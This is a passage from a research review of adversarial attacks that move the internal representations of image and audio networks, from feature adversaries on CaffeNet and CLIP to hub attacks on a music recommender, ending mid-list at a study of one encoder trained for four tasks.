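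Most of the experiments used CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet, trained on ImageNet photographs in 1,000 categories. The search usually targeted the layer FC7, whose 4,096 outputs feed directly into the final layer, which computes the class scores. FC7 is therefore the embedding, and the final layer is the head.

In a trial with 100 random pairs, CaffeNet never gave the perturbed image the source's label, and it gave the guide's label in 95% of cases. Five other networks gave the guide's label in 97% to 100% of cases.

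With a limit of 10 levels, the average distance remaining between the embeddings of the perturbed image and the guide was 12% of the original distance between source and guide. Sabour and colleagues also compared the displacement with the normal variation within a class, using more than 20,000 source-guide pairs. Only 8% of the perturbed images were closer to their source than the average distance between two images of the source's class.

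All these pairs combine just 20 source images with a large set of guides. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an image can be moved to almost any target, but weaker evidence that almost any image can be moved.

An image search that used these embeddings would mostly return the guide's results when given a perturbed image. Sabour and colleagues found the three nearest neighbours of each perturbed image, excluding the guide, and compared them with the guide's three nearest neighbours. On CaffeNet, all three matched in 71% of cases and at least two in 95%. On GoogLeNet, the figures were 87% and 100%.

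The embeddings of the perturbed images also looked ordinary. Sabour and colleagues fitted a Gaussian distribution to the embeddings of some natural images near each guide, and it described the perturbed images about as well as it described other natural images nearby. The result was similar for guide photographs the network had not seen in training. A detector that looks for unusual embeddings would probably miss these images.

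The researchers reconstructed pictures from the representations at successive layers to see where in the network the change happened. The reconstructions resembled the source at early layers and the guide at later ones, usually switching at the layer that the search had targeted. We would expect this if the perturbation starts small and grows as it passes through the network.

The method did not always work on low-resolution images or handwritten characters, where the limit sometimes had to be so high that the guide became visible. It also often failed at FC7 on a copy of CaffeNet fine-tuned to recognise photographic styles.

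### Architecture or training

Sabour and colleagues repeated the search on untrained copies of CaffeNet to test whether the effect depends on what a network has learned. Some copies had ordinary random weights, and others had random weights adjusted to be orthonormal, which keeps a layer from stretching some directions much more than others. The table gives the average remaining distance between the perturbed image and the guide at FC7, as a share of the original distance.

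| Largest change to a pixel value | Trained | Random, orthonormal | Random, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 levels | 32% | 34% | 52% |
| 10 levels | 12% | 12% | 26% |
| 15 levels | 7% | 7% | 13% |
| 25 levels | 5% | 5% | 4% |

The network's structure is evidently enough to make feature adversaries possible, which agrees with the later proof that networks with random weights have adversarial examples. Training may still matter, because the second convolutional layer was easier to manipulate in the trained network than in the two random ones. With perturbations limited to 10 levels, 66% of the distance remained in the trained network, compared with 78% and 81% in the random ones.

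They also tested whether excessive linearity could explain the effect by replacing the network with its linear approximation at the source image. Perturbations computed from this approximation never removed more than about 20% of the distance. A successful search has to account for the network's curvature, for example by recomputing the gradient after every step.

### Crossing a boundary or relocating a representation

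An attack on the label succeeds once a wrong class has the highest score, so it can leave much of the representation unchanged.

An attack often changes the label to one that the network had already ranked highly. In *FDA*, Ganeshan, B.S. and Babu (2019) ran a standard label attack on the classifier ResNet-152 with a limit of 4 levels, and it changed 99.6% of the predictions. On average, the new label had ranked about 5th of 1,000 before the attack, and the old label fell only to about 22nd.

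A feature adversary has to move the whole representation close to the guide's. If φ(x + δ) is almost equal to φ(g), the head receives almost the same input as it would for the guide, so it will usually give the same output. This is why the predicted label matched the guide's in at least 95% of the trials, even though the objective did not include labels. Any other reasonably smooth head on the same encoder should also usually give the output it gives for the guide.

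Sabour and colleagues compared the two types by checking which units were active, meaning they had a nonzero output. They divided the number of units active for both the original and the perturbed image by the number active for at least one of the two.

| Layer | Overlap, feature adversaries | Overlap, label adversaries |
|---|---|---|
| First convolutional | 78% | 94% |
| Third convolutional | 60% | 85% |
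| Fifth convolutional | 33% | 70% |
| FC7 | 12% | 39% |

The label adversaries also fitted in less well with the natural images closest to them.

An overlap of 39% is still a large change, so the two types differ partly in degree. In *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017), Dong, Su and colleagues made 500,000 label adversaries designed to fool three networks at once. In the last convolutional layer, these images were 20% to 27% closer to real images of the target class than images of the original class normally are. The targets were the ten least likely classes for each image, so the perturbations probably had to move the representation further than an attack that stops at the nearest wrong label.

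One unit in VGG-16 responded to birds' heads in ordinary photographs. Among the adversarial images, it responded to various objects that the network misclassified as birds, but not to actual birds with a different target label.

A label adversary changes the task output by definition, and a feature adversary nearly always does so when the guide belongs to another class. Finding a case where the representation moves but the output stays the same would take a search that holds the output fixed, or a guide for which the head gives the same output as for the source. The experiments by Sabour and colleagues show how far a small perturbation can move a representation, but not how far it can do so without changing the output.

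### Faces and captions

In some systems, the head does little more than measure the distance between embeddings. A face recognition system, for example, typically stores an average embedding for each person and accepts a new photograph if its embedding is close enough to that average. An attacker therefore only needs to move the photograph's embedding.

In *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features*, Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016) perturbed photographs of twelve celebrities to try to make each one match every other person in a collection of 2,622. The system compared faces using embeddings from the VGG Face network, with the acceptance threshold set so that one in 1,000 comparisons between different people would wrongly count as a match. Every attempt succeeded, whether the system used Euclidean or cosine distance. When the target was the complete VGG Face classifier, about 98% of attempts succeeded,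 and the perturbations were slightly more visible by a measure of image similarity.

Rozsa and colleagues conclude that systems based on embeddings are easier to attack than complete classifiers. Part of the difference could come from the acceptance rule. The attack on the distance-based systems only had to bring the image within the threshold distance of the target, while the attack on the classifier had to make the target score higher than everyone else. With a false match rate of one in 1,000, even an unaltered photograph would match two or three of the 2,622 people by chance.

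Ganeshan and colleagues studied attacks on an encoder with a more complicated head. Their Feature Disruptive Attack uses no guide image. In every layer, it weakens the units that respond strongly to the original image and strengthens the others. They computed the perturbations using only Inception-V3, an image classifier, and tested them on Show and Tell, a captioning system whose encoder is a fine-tuned Inception-V3.

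CIDEr measures how closely captions agree with those written by people. Captions scored 103 for clean images and between 47 and 49 after each of three label attacks with the same limit of 8 levels. After the Feature Disruptive Attack they scored 4.9, close to the 2.8 for images of pure noise. The label attacks made the classifier get the label wrong but kept much of the information that a captioner needs.

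In Inception-V3's embedding, the average cosine distance from the clean image (one minus the cosine similarity) was 0.55 for the Feature Disruptive Attack and 0.51 for one of the label attacks. Their caption scores differed by a factor of ten, which the size of the displacement would not have predicted. Further training may have widened the gap between the two distances in the captioner's own encoder, but the direction of a displacement probably affects a head's output more than its length does.

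### Frozen encoders with unknown tasks

Developers who build on a shared encoder often freeze its weights and train only a small head. CLIP is one of the most popular encoders for this. OpenAI trained it to give a photograph and its caption similar embeddings. An attacker can download the encoder without knowing which systems use it or for what purpose.

Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025), in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, perturbed images using only the encoder, with no labels or captions. Their attack changes both the final embedding and the attention map, which determines how strongly each part of the image influences the others. With a limit of 8 levels, it had these effects:

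- **Classification.** CLIP's accuracy at naming the objects in 1,000 ImageNet photographs fell to 0%.
- **Captioning.** The CIDEr score of BLIP-2, a captioning system that uses CLIP's image encoder, fell from 1.29 to 0.07 (on a scale where the scores above would be divided by 100).
- **Segmentation.** A system that uses the encoder DINOv2 to outline objects had its overlap with the correct outlines cut from 0.42 to 0.008, where 1 is perfect.
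- **Depth.** The error of a DINOv2 system that estimates distances rose from 0.49 to 1.46. An attack designed for that task raised it to 2.60.

Changing the embedding alone was almost enough for classification, but the attention map mattered more for captions, outlines and depth. These tasks depend on where things are in the image, which a single embedding may not capture. *Bridging the Task Gap* (2025) similarly reports that even small perturbations disrupt CLIP, while disrupting object detection takes perturbations with more fine detail.

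Silva and colleagues report the damage to each task but not how far the embeddings moved. Their perturbations had little effect on models other than the one attacked. When they computed perturbations from one CLIP model and tested them on three others, the attack succeeded in only 2% to 11% of cases by the strictest retrieval measure.

In a more ambitious attack, the attacker chooses in advance what the unknown head will output. In *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) chose one image as the target and trained a network to perturb any other image so that its embedding would match the target's. Sabour and colleagues had used essentially the same objective a decade earlier. Lei, Yang and colleagues then trained classifiers on the frozen encoder and checked whether the perturbed images received the target's label.

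For ten encoders trained without the attacker's knowledge of the later task, the average attack success rate was between 61% and 100%, depending on which images the attacker and the developer used. For CLIP, it was between 68% and 100%. Training the encoder further together with the head gave little protection, with average success rates of 84% to 100% for six encoders. These figures are hard to compare with those from other studies because Lei and colleagues give no numerical limit for the perturbations, and the ten encoders were trained on very small images.

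An encoder's sensitivity can also help detect attacks. According to *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026), CLIP's embeddings shift further as an adversarial perturbation gets stronger. The proposed detector compares an image's embedding with those of a few fixed captions and needs no access to the classifier under attack.

Artists and photographers can use feature adversaries to protect their images. Glaze, which Shawn Shan and colleagues released in 2023, perturbs a picture so that an image generator's encoder represents it as if it had a different style, and a generator trained on it therefore learns the wrong style. PhotoGuard, which Hadi Salman and colleagues introduced the same year, gives a photograph an unrelated representation, such as that of a plain grey image, so that AI editing tools produce unrealistic results. However, in *Adversarial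 Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024), Robert Hönig and colleagues found that simple processing, such as enlarging the image with standard software, defeated Glaze and similar tools. LightShed, which Hanna Foerster and colleagues presented in 2025, is a network that learns to detect and remove protective perturbations. Artists can't update copies of an image that others have already downloaded, so anyone who wants to imitate them can wait for a better removal method.

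### Whether an image that moves towards "dog" contains a dog

CLIP embeds text as well as images, so an attacker can perturb a photograph of a car to move its embedding towards that of the word "dog". The similarity between the two embeddings would rise even if no other model could detect a dog in the image, because it is measured with the same encoder that the attack optimised against. Researchers nevertheless often cite the increase as evidence that the perturbation has added the target concept to the image.

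In *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?*, Yang and Zhou (2026) tested whether the similarity predicts what an independent model recognises. They attacked six encoders: ordinary CLIP, four versions of CLIP trained on optimised perturbations (adversarial training), and SigLIP, a similar model with a different training objective. They limited the changes to 4, 16 or 64 levels. A change of 64 levels is a quarter of the full range and would normally be easy to see. They tested 300 image-target pairs for each encoder and limit.

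Their main judge was ResNet-50, a classifier trained separately on labelled photographs. They measured how much the perturbation raised the judge's score for the target class relative to all other classes. They then subtracted the average rise for 16 randomly chosen classes:

evidence = rise for the target − average rise for 16 other classes.

A perturbation that merely scrambled the judge's scores would therefore get about zero.

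To find out what a meaningful score would be, they blended source images with real photographs of the target. The score rose steadily as the real photograph's share of the blend increased. Before the main experiments, they set the reference level at 5.37, the score for an equal blend. A repeat with other images gave 4.65, so the level is uncertain by about 15%.

These are the results at 64 levels, from the experiment that included all six encoders:

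| Encoder | Similarity to the target text | Evidence from the judge | Target in the judge's top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.49 | 0.66 | 2.0% |
| FARE (adversarially trained CLIP) | 0.38 | 3.29 | 18.0% |
| TeCoA (adversarially trained CLIP) | 0.32 | 4.98 | 26.7% |
| PMG (adversarially trained CLIP) | 0.32 | 4.90 | 26.3% |
| TRADES (adversarially trained CLIP) | 0.32 | 4.30 | 21.3% |
| SigLIP | 0.28 | 0.35 | 1.3% |

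Ordinary CLIP had the highest similarity to the target, but the judge could recognise almost no evidence. Across ordinary CLIP's images, the rise in similarity was almost uncorrelated with the amount of evidence (−0.04 to 0.00 at the three limits). In a separate set of images, a stronger attack raised the similarity from 0.49 to 0.63, while the evidence fell from 0.75 to 0.61.

In the adversarially trained encoders, larger rises in similarity were correlated with more evidence (0.24 to 0.51). None of these encoders reached the reference level of 5.37, but TeCoA and PMG exceeded the lower estimate of 4.65, so Yang and Zhou treat those two results as inconclusive. Of the three limits, only 4 levels would usually keep the changes hard to see. At that limit, the evidence was below 0.4 for every encoder, although CLIP's similarity was already 0.43.

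Similarity scores aren't useful for comparing encoders either. Yang and Zhou had predicted that encoders with higher similarity would provide less evidence, as in an earlier experiment with three encoders. The prediction failed when they added the remaining encoders, because SigLIP had the lowest similarity and also provided the least evidence.

We can therefore use a displacement towards "dog" to predict how systems built on that encoder will probably treat the image, but not to judge whether the image has any features of a dog that another model could use. Yang and Zhou cite an example from *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, by Tingwei Zhang and colleagues (2024). An independent classifier recognised the target in none of the perturbed images, but it did so in 64% of the pictures that a generator produced from those images' embeddings.

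Sabour and colleagues had found something similar with feature adversaries. On average, other networks misclassified 54% of the images made for one network, but usually didn't give them the guide's label. The perturbation changed the other networks' representations enough to cause errors, but didn't move them close to the guide's.

Ilyas and colleagues found that adversarial perturbations contain real information about the target class. They trained a new network on a large set of perturbed images, and it could pick up a faint pattern common to many of them. Yang and Zhou tested whether an existing network would recognise the target in a single image, which requires a much stronger signal, so the two findings need not conflict.

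To compare ordinary and adversarially trained CLIP, Yang and Zhou mostly used encoders that others had released. The encoders may differ in other ways too, so the experiment can't establish that adversarial training caused the difference in results. They also used neural networks as judges and did not test whether people could see the target in any of the images.

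## Music experiments with optimised perturbations

Most music networks take a spectrogram as input instead of a waveform, so a researcher can treat each cell of the spectrogram as a pixel and reuse attacks designed for images. But changing the cells freely usually produces a spectrogram that no recording could have. To get a playable perturbed file, the attack has to correct the spectrogram after each step or change the waveform directly.

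### Turning a perturbed spectrogram back into sound

In *Deep Learning and Music Adversaries*, Kereliuk, Sturm and Larsen (2015) corrected the spectrogram. They divided each recording into frames of 1,024 samples, or 46 milliseconds, and computed the strength of 513 frequencies in each frame. Neighbouring frames overlapped by half, so nearly every sample belonged to two frames.

Because of this overlap, an attack cannot change one frame independently of the next. If it computes a spectrogram in which one frame is silent and both neighbours are unchanged, no sound has that spectrogram. The silent frame shares its first half with the previous frame and its second half with the next, so silencing it would also silence half of each neighbour and change their spectra.

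Kereliuk and colleagues used a version of PGD that repeats these steps up to 100 times:

1. Change the spectrogram slightly in the direction that raises the network's confidence in a chosen genre, and set any negative values to zero.
2. Combine the new strengths with the phases of the original recording (the timing of each frequency's oscillation, which the spectrogram omits) and convert the result to a waveform.
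3. Compute the spectrogram of that waveform.
4. If the total change is too large, blend the new spectrogram with the original until it is within the limit.

Steps 2 and 3 are a single round of the Griffin-Lim algorithm, a standard way to find a sound whose spectrogram is close to a given one. Blending can make the spectrogram slightly invalid again, because the average of two valid spectrograms isn't always valid. The sound people hear may therefore differ slightly from what the network received.

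### Forcing a genre

Kereliuk and colleagues attacked two kinds of genre classifier, a fully connected network and a convolutional network, which slides the same filters across the spectrogram. The fully connected network classified one frame at a time, and the convolutional network classified 100 frames (about 2.35 seconds) at a time. Both labelled each 30-second excerpt with the genre that had the highest average probability over the excerpt.

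The music came from GTZAN, which contains 1,000 excerpts, and the Latin Music Database, which contains 3,229 tracks. Each collection covers ten genres. The researchers put all of each artist's music in either the training set or the test set, which matters for GTZAN because all 100 of its pop excerpts come from four artists. A classifier using the fully connected network's features scored 81% with a random split of GTZAN, but only 49% after the researchers separated the artists and removed faulty files.

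Kereliuk and colleagues used the Latin Music Database for their most severe test. They tried to make every answer wrong, with practically no limit on the size of the perturbation, and repeated the test on adversarially trained networks.

| Network | Training | Accuracy on original music | Accuracy under attack | Average SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Ordinary | 0.63 | 0.03 | 37.8 dB |
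| Fully connected | Adversarial | 0.55 | 0.06 | 36.5 dB |
| Convolutional | Ordinary | 0.63 | 0.21 | 9.6 dB |
| Convolutional | Adversarial | 0.56 | 0.21 | 9.7 dB |

The convolutional network was harder to fool, even with perturbations about 28 dB louder. Hoedt, Flexer and Widmer (2022) give a rough guide to audibility in *Defending a Music Recommender Against Hubness-Based Adversarial Attacks*. They judge perturbations to be hardly perceptible at signal-to-noise ratios above 40 dB, audible at least in comparison with the original between 20 and 40 dB, and usually obvious or even disruptive below 20 dB. By this guide, slight changes fooled the fully connected network, while most of the perturbations that fooled the convolutional one were obvious noise.

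Kereliuk and colleagues did not explain the difference. The number of inputs is unlikely to be the reason, because the convolutional network uses 100 times as many for each decision, which should make it more vulnerable if small changes add up. Its pooling layers, which keep only the strongest response in each small area, may have given the search less useful gradients. In that case, a better search might find quieter perturbations.

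In another test, they tried to make the fully connected network assign each of GTZAN's ten genres to each of ten pieces of music. They succeeded in all but one case. The average SNR was 34.5 dB when they required a confidence of at least 50%, and 26.8 dB when they required 90%. Some genres required much larger changes than others. At the lower confidence, the network classified a track by the electronic group Simian Mobile Disco as pop at an SNR of 47 dB, but as blues only at 31 dB.

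Kereliuk and colleagues describe these changes as very minor but "certainly perceptible", unlike the perturbations in the early image experiments. The pitches, rhythm, lyrics and instruments all stayed the same, and most of the difference was at high frequencies. The networks evidently relied heavily on details that have little to do with genre.

### Why adversarial training did not help

Adversarial training reduced accuracy on original music by seven or eight percentage points and gave almost no protection. Kereliuk and colleagues suggest that there are so many adversarial examples, packed so densely, that training on a few of them isn't enough.

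The method they used to perturb training examples was also much weaker than their attack. The full attack was too slow to run during training, so they made each training example with a single gradient step and left out the correction that keeps the spectrogram valid. The networks therefore learned to resist crude perturbations but were tested on ones refined over up to 100 steps.

A later experiment with stronger methods had better results, although it used birdsong instead of music. Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, perturbed the spectrograms and, slightly, the network's weights during training. When the training perturbations targeted the model's output, a score for how much performance the model keeps under attacks on its embedding rose from 0.74 to 0.89 for one of the two models.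 The protection therefore carried over to attacks with a different target.

Adversarial training also improved accuracy on unperturbed recordings, by up to 10.5% in relative terms. Heinrich and colleagues tested their models on recordings made under very different conditions from the training data, which may be why they saw a gain where Kereliuk and colleagues saw a loss. The 2015 failure is therefore weak evidence about adversarial training for audio in general.

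### A second classifier on the same activations

In their experiment most informative about representations, Kereliuk and colleagues used a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, in place of the fully connected network's own output layer. They trained the forest on the mean and standard deviation of each hidden unit's activation over five-second windows, using all three hidden layers.

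The attack was designed to make the network's own output layer assign at least 90% confidence to a randomly chosen genre for each of 290 GTZAN excerpts. It did not use the forest, but the forest's accuracy still fell from 0.49 to chance level, which is 0.1 for ten genres. The average SNR was 23.0 dB, so the perturbations had about 1/200 of the music's power.

If the attack had changed only the network's final output, the forest would have been unaffected. The hidden activations must have moved far enough to cause errors in the forest, which the attack was not designed to target. These errors are stronger evidence of a large displacement than a wrong label from the original network would be.

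The result has two possible explanations. The activations may have come to resemble those of another genre, as in the image experiments with feature adversaries, so that the forest predicted the same randomly chosen target genres as the network. Or the activations may have become so disordered that the forest's predictions were effectively random. Either would give an accuracy of about 0.1, and Kereliuk and colleagues did not report how often the forest predicted the attack's target.

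The two heads were also fairly similar, since both were trained on the same genre labels and probably used many of the same features. A head for tempo or key might have kept working. The network's features were not especially good to begin with. A simple classifier using standard timbre measures and no neural network did better than the forest on the same GTZAN excerpts.

### Perturbing the waveform directly

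Prinz, Flexer and Widmer (2021), in *On End-to-End White-Box Adversarial Attacks in Music Information Retrieval*, avoided invalid spectrograms by changing only the sound samples, so every result is a real waveform. They wrote the spectrogram calculation as a differentiable function and placed it in front of the network, which let them compute a gradient for each sample.

The researchers attacked a convolutional network that recognises 12 kinds of sound, including accordion, gong and singing. They chose clips of single instruments and voices partly because added noise is easier to hear in them than in a full mix.

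Two of their four attacks raised the loss for the correct label, one in a single step and the other with PGD. The other two were versions of Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner's method, which picks a wrong label and minimises essentially the same objective that Szegedy and colleagues had used for images. The second version replaced the penalty ‖δ‖² with a comparison of spectrograms at several resolutions, to better reflect hearing. The table gives results on 200 clips, with settings chosen to change the label of about 180 or more.

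| Change to the clips | Labels changed | Accuracy | Average SNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.835 | – |
| Random white noise | – | 0.785 | 42.7 dB |
| Single gradient step | 179 | 0.130 | −24.8 dB |
| PGD | 191 | 0.026 | 16.5 dB |
| Carlini-Wagner | 180 | 0.094 | 43.0 dB |
| Carlini-Wagner, several resolutions | 196 | 0.024 | 39.5 dB |

The single-step attack worked only when the noise was far louder than the music. PGD keeps the perturbation within a limit but doesn't minimise it. When Prinz and colleagues accepted about 150 changed labels, the average SNR with PGD was 40 dB. They judged that perturbations near 40 dB are usually inaudible or sound like faint high-frequency noise.

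The attack could also change the predicted label of almost any clip to a chosen instrument. Accordion had been one of the hardest labels to reach, but the first Carlini-Wagner version reached it on 184 of 188 clips, at an average of 37 dB.

### A recommender that compares representations

Music recommenders often have no label for an attack to change. Prinz and colleagues attacked a recommender from the FM4 Soundpark, a website where musicians upload their songs. The recommender's encoder is a fixed formula rather than a neural network. It summarises the timbre of a song's middle two minutes as a Gaussian distribution over 20 measurements. The recommender then suggests the five songs whose distributions are closest to the current song's.

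Such systems tend to produce hubs, songs that are close to an unusually large number of others. The 15,750 songs appeared in five recommendation lists each on average, but some appeared in hundreds and more than a third appeared in none. Prinz and colleagues called a song a hub if it appeared in more than 25 lists.

Their attack perturbs a song x to bring its representation close to that of the nearest hub t:

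minimise ‖δ‖² + α · D(φ(x + δ), φ(t)),

where D measures the difference between two distributions and α is a weight. Sabour and colleagues' feature adversaries for images rest on the same idea, with an ordinary photograph in place of the hub.

Before the attack, 4.1% of the songs were hubs. The attack turned another 40.5% into hubs, which then appeared in 48.5 recommendation lists on average. The average SNR was 39 dB. Songs that did not become hubs often gained recommendations too. More than 90% of all songs appeared in more lists than before, including 92% of those the system had never recommended.

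This directly shows that a hardly audible change can move a representation far enough to affect the result, because the representation's position determines that result. It does not show how far the songs moved. The distance may have been small, because a hub has so many neighbours that a modest move towards it can put a song into dozens of lists.

Hoedt and colleagues found that they could prevent most of these attacks without changing the encoder. They replaced the distance between songs x and t with one based on mutual proximity, the share of other songs that are both

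- further from x than t is, and
- further from t than x is.

Suppose a catalogue has 5,000 songs and the nearest neighbour of song x is a hub, but 2,000 songs are closer to the hub than x is. The mutual proximity of x and the hub is then at most 0.6. If x and another song are each other's tenth-nearest neighbours, their mutual proximity is at least 0.99, so the recommender now ranks that song above the hub.

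In a test with 5,000 songs, the original attack succeeded for 44.1%. The same search succeeded for 2.5% when it was set to stop only once a song was a hub under the new distance. A version that minimised an approximation of the new distance, with no penalty for loud perturbations, succeeded for 5.7%, at an average SNR of only 20 dB. That approximation is almost flat for songs that are far apart, which may have given the search little guidance, so a better attack might succeed more often.

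Changing only how representations were compared made most displacements harmless for this purpose, although the encoder remained exactly as sensitive as before.

### Replacing short passages

*MAIA* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent attack that replaces short passages of a recording instead of adding noise. The attack finds the passages that influence the model most and replaces them with new audio from GACELA, a generator designed to fill gaps in music. It then adjusts the new audio to mislead the model and passes it through the generator again. This last step has a similar purpose to the spectrogram correction by Kereliuk and colleagues, but it is meant to produce plausible music, not just valid sound.

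A second version needs only the model's answers. It silences half-second pieces of the recording one at a time to find which affect the answer most, divides the most important piece further, and then tries up to 1,000 variations of the generated audio.

Liu and colleagues attacked CoverHunter, which recognises different performances of the same song by comparing embeddings, and a genre classifier on GTZAN. They measured CoverHunter's performance by mean average precision, which is 1 if all versions of the right song rank first. One hundred listeners rated how noticeable the changes were, from 1 (highly noticeable) to 5 (no perceivable difference).

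| Attack | Cover songs: precision | Cover songs: listeners' rating | Genre: accuracy | Genre: listeners' rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.845 | – | 0.828 | – |
| PGD | 0.619 | 3.1 | 0.551 | 3.2 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.560 | 3.4 | 0.512 | 3.3 |
| MAIA, full access | 0.488 | 4.0 | 0.466 | 3.8 |
| MAIA, answers only | 0.594 | 3.6 | 0.601 | 3.3 |

The cover song result is more relevant to encoders. CoverHunter has to give similar embeddings to performances of the same song that may differ in tempo, key and instruments, yet rewriting short passages was enough to disrupt its rankings.

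The size of the effect is uncertain. Liu and colleagues report that the full-access attack fooled the genre classifier on 93.5% of excerpts, which would leave its accuracy at 6.5% at most, but they report an accuracy of 46.6%. They don't explain the discrepancy. The accuracy figures imply that the attack reduced the number of correct answers by about 44%.

The advantage over older methods may also be smaller than it looks. All the full-access attacks ran for at most ten iterations, while the Carlini-Wagner attack on the instrument classifier typically needed more than 50. A rating of 4.0 also means that listeners still noticed a slight difference.

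### Worst cases and normal use

Nearly all these attacks are white-box, meaning the attacker knows the model's weights or formula and can compute gradients. They show the worst case but don't measure how likely it is in normal use.

The experiment by Prinz and colleagues suggests that accidental harm to a classifier is rare, at least from white noise. At about 43 dB, the instrument classifier got around 10 fewer answers right out of 200 with random noise, and about 148 fewer with optimised noise. But real equipment does more than add white noise, and the systematic changes made by compression and filtering could do more damage.

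A deliberate attack on the recommender is more realistic, since musicians can upload their own songs. But the attacker would also need to know the formula and the representations of the other songs in the catalogue.

Some models are sensitive to changes much simpler than those computed from gradients. In *I Guess That's Why They Call it the Blues*, Kelly and Chockler (2026) tested five modern audio networks fine-tuned on GTZAN, using only the networks' outputs. They split each 30-second excerpt into about 240,000 frequencies, each a steady tone lasting the whole excerpt, and searched for the ones that mattered most to the predicted genre. Changing the strength of a single frequency changed the predicted genre for 18% to 58% of the correctly classified excerpts, depending on the model. With changes to up to 1,000 frequencies, the range was 48% to 82%.

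This was still a search for the most sensitive frequencies, so it doesn't show how often a random change would cause a failure. Kelly and Chockler also found that saving the audio as an ordinary WAV file often undid the change in genre, because the format rounds each sample to a whole number. The new genre persisted when they passed the unrounded numbers straight to the model.

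## Music and sound experiments with ordinary changes

Early tests with ordinary changes measured only how often a music system gave the right label. They showed that some systems relied on properties of a recording that listeners ignore or cannot hear. Kim and colleagues, and later several other groups, measured the embeddings themselves.

### Tempo as a hidden cue

*A Simple Method to Determine if a Music Information Retrieval System is a "Horse"* (Sturm, 2014) proposes changing a recording in ways that should not matter and checking whether the system's accuracy changes. The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof but was reacting to involuntary cues from its questioners. Sturm tested three music systems with excellent scores and concluded that they did not use musical knowledge. In *A Review of Validity and its Relationship to Music Information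 Research*, Sturm and Flexer (2023) point out that failures after irrelevant changes can reveal what a system relies on.

*The "Horse" Inside* (Sturm, 2016) analyses a system that labels ballroom dance music. The system divides a recording into ten-second segments, summarises the sound every 5 milliseconds, and compares each segment with delayed copies of itself. A neural network then classifies the dance from the results for all the delays.

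Music with a beat every half second matches itself well when delayed by 100 steps. Speeding it up by 6% moves the best match to about 94 steps, so the network receives a different pattern. The rhythm is still the same, and a listener would normally name the same dance. But each ballroom dance tends to have a characteristic tempo, so a network can get many labels right from tempo alone.

In *¿El Caballo Viejo?*, Sturm, Kereliuk and Larsen tested the same kind of network on the Latin Music Database, where tempo seems less closely tied to the label. The original version of this network had won an international contest for recognising Latin genres in 2013. Tempo changes of at most 6% could greatly lower or raise the accuracy of the network they tested. Many listeners would probably notice a 6% change in a direct comparison.

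In *Tuning Frequency Dependency in Music Classification*, Qin and Lerch (2019) used pitch shifts and found signs that a genre classifier depends on the frequency to which the musicians tuned their instruments, which has nothing to do with genre.

### Sound below the range of hearing

Rodríguez-Algarra, Sturm and Maruri-Aguilar (2016), in *Analysing Scattering-Based Music Content Analysis Systems*, found that a music genre classifier relied on inaudible sound. The classifier used the scattering transform, the audio representation with a proof of stability, and had some of the best published scores on GTZAN. The researchers traced how it computed its features and found that 12 of the 85 from the first round of wavelets measure frequencies below 20 Hz, roughly the lower limit of human hearing.

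They trained classifiers on the original recordings, then filtered the test recordings to weaken everything below 20 Hz by at least 30 dB. They heard no difference between the two versions. The table gives the percentage of recordings labelled correctly, averaged over the ten genres. The "clean split" leaves out faulty files and puts no artist in both the training and test sets, following Kereliuk and colleagues.

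| Features | Random split, original | Random split, filtered | Clean split, original | Clean split, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrogram | 78.0 | 39.2 | 53.3 | 30.1 |
| Scattering, one round | 79.2 | 31.6 | 55.0 | 22.4 |
| Scattering, two rounds | 88.0 | 50.8 | 66.5 | 44.5 |
| Scattering, three rounds | 83.6 | 64.8 | 68.3 | 53.2 |

The guarantee that a perturbation never moves the scattering representation by more than its own size doesn't cover the last step of this system, which takes the logarithm of every feature. Weakening a band by 30 dB divides its amplitude by about 32, which lowers the natural logarithm of that amplitude by about 3.5, however faint the band was. The system adds a small constant before taking the logarithm, so the drop is smaller for bands that were already almost silent. A change with very little energy can therefore move several features a long way.

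The 12 inaudible features contained a lot of information about the labels. Using only these features, a decision tree (a simple classifier that applies a series of yes-or-no rules) labelled 60.4% of recordings correctly in the random split and 22.5% in the clean split, where guessing would give 10%. Much of the information therefore probably reflected particular artists or recordings, for example through rumble from the equipment, rather than genres.

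The classifiers depended on these features even when the features were of little use. On the clean split, filtering more than halved the one-round system's accuracy.

Rodríguez-Algarra and colleagues measured labels, so we do not know how far the whole representation moved. There is an unusually good case that the change is imperceptible, though, because it lies outside the range of hearing and the case does not depend on an estimated threshold.

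### Different copies of the same recording

AcousticBrainz is a public database of music descriptions. Volunteers ran its analysis software on their own music files and uploaded the results, which include classifiers' confidence scores for genre, mood and other properties. *Can't trust the feeling?* (Liem and Mostert, 2020) examined about 1.8 million of these submissions. The database had at least two submissions for 299,097 recordings, and those for the same recording should have been nearly identical.

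Liem and Mostert could observe how the task outputs differed between copies of a recording, but they could not isolate the cause because the comparison was not a designed experiment. The copies could differ in file format, compression and software version, and the database contains no audio for repeating the analysis.

The genre classifiers labelled copies of the same recording consistently but were heavily biased towards certain genres, and one labelled a large share of all music "electronic". A gender classifier's output often changed between copies even though its confidence hardly changed, apparently because the confidence was close to 0.5.

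Some confidence scores were suspiciously common. In about a fifth of all submissions, the confidence that the music was acoustic was between 0.09 and 0.10. Liem and Mostert compared these submissions with those that had no suspicious scores, using a measure that is 0 when two groups have the same distribution and 1 when their distributions do not overlap. The groups differed by 0.61 to 0.70 in software version, 0.42 in bit rate and 0.34 in file format, but only by 0.12 to 0.14 in genre. Most of the unusual scores therefore seem to come from how the files were processed rather than from the choice of music.

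The software versions computed basic features of the sound differently, while the classifiers that used those features stayed the same, so the representation must have changed for at least some recordings. But new software changes the encoder φ rather than the input x, so this part of the result doesn't show sensitivity to the input. The differences in bit rate and format are more relevant but less conclusive, because people with newer software may have had different kinds of files.

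### One network trained for four tasks

Kim and colleagues measured embeddings under controlled changes. They trained the same encoder architecture separately for four tasks:

- assigning tags to music
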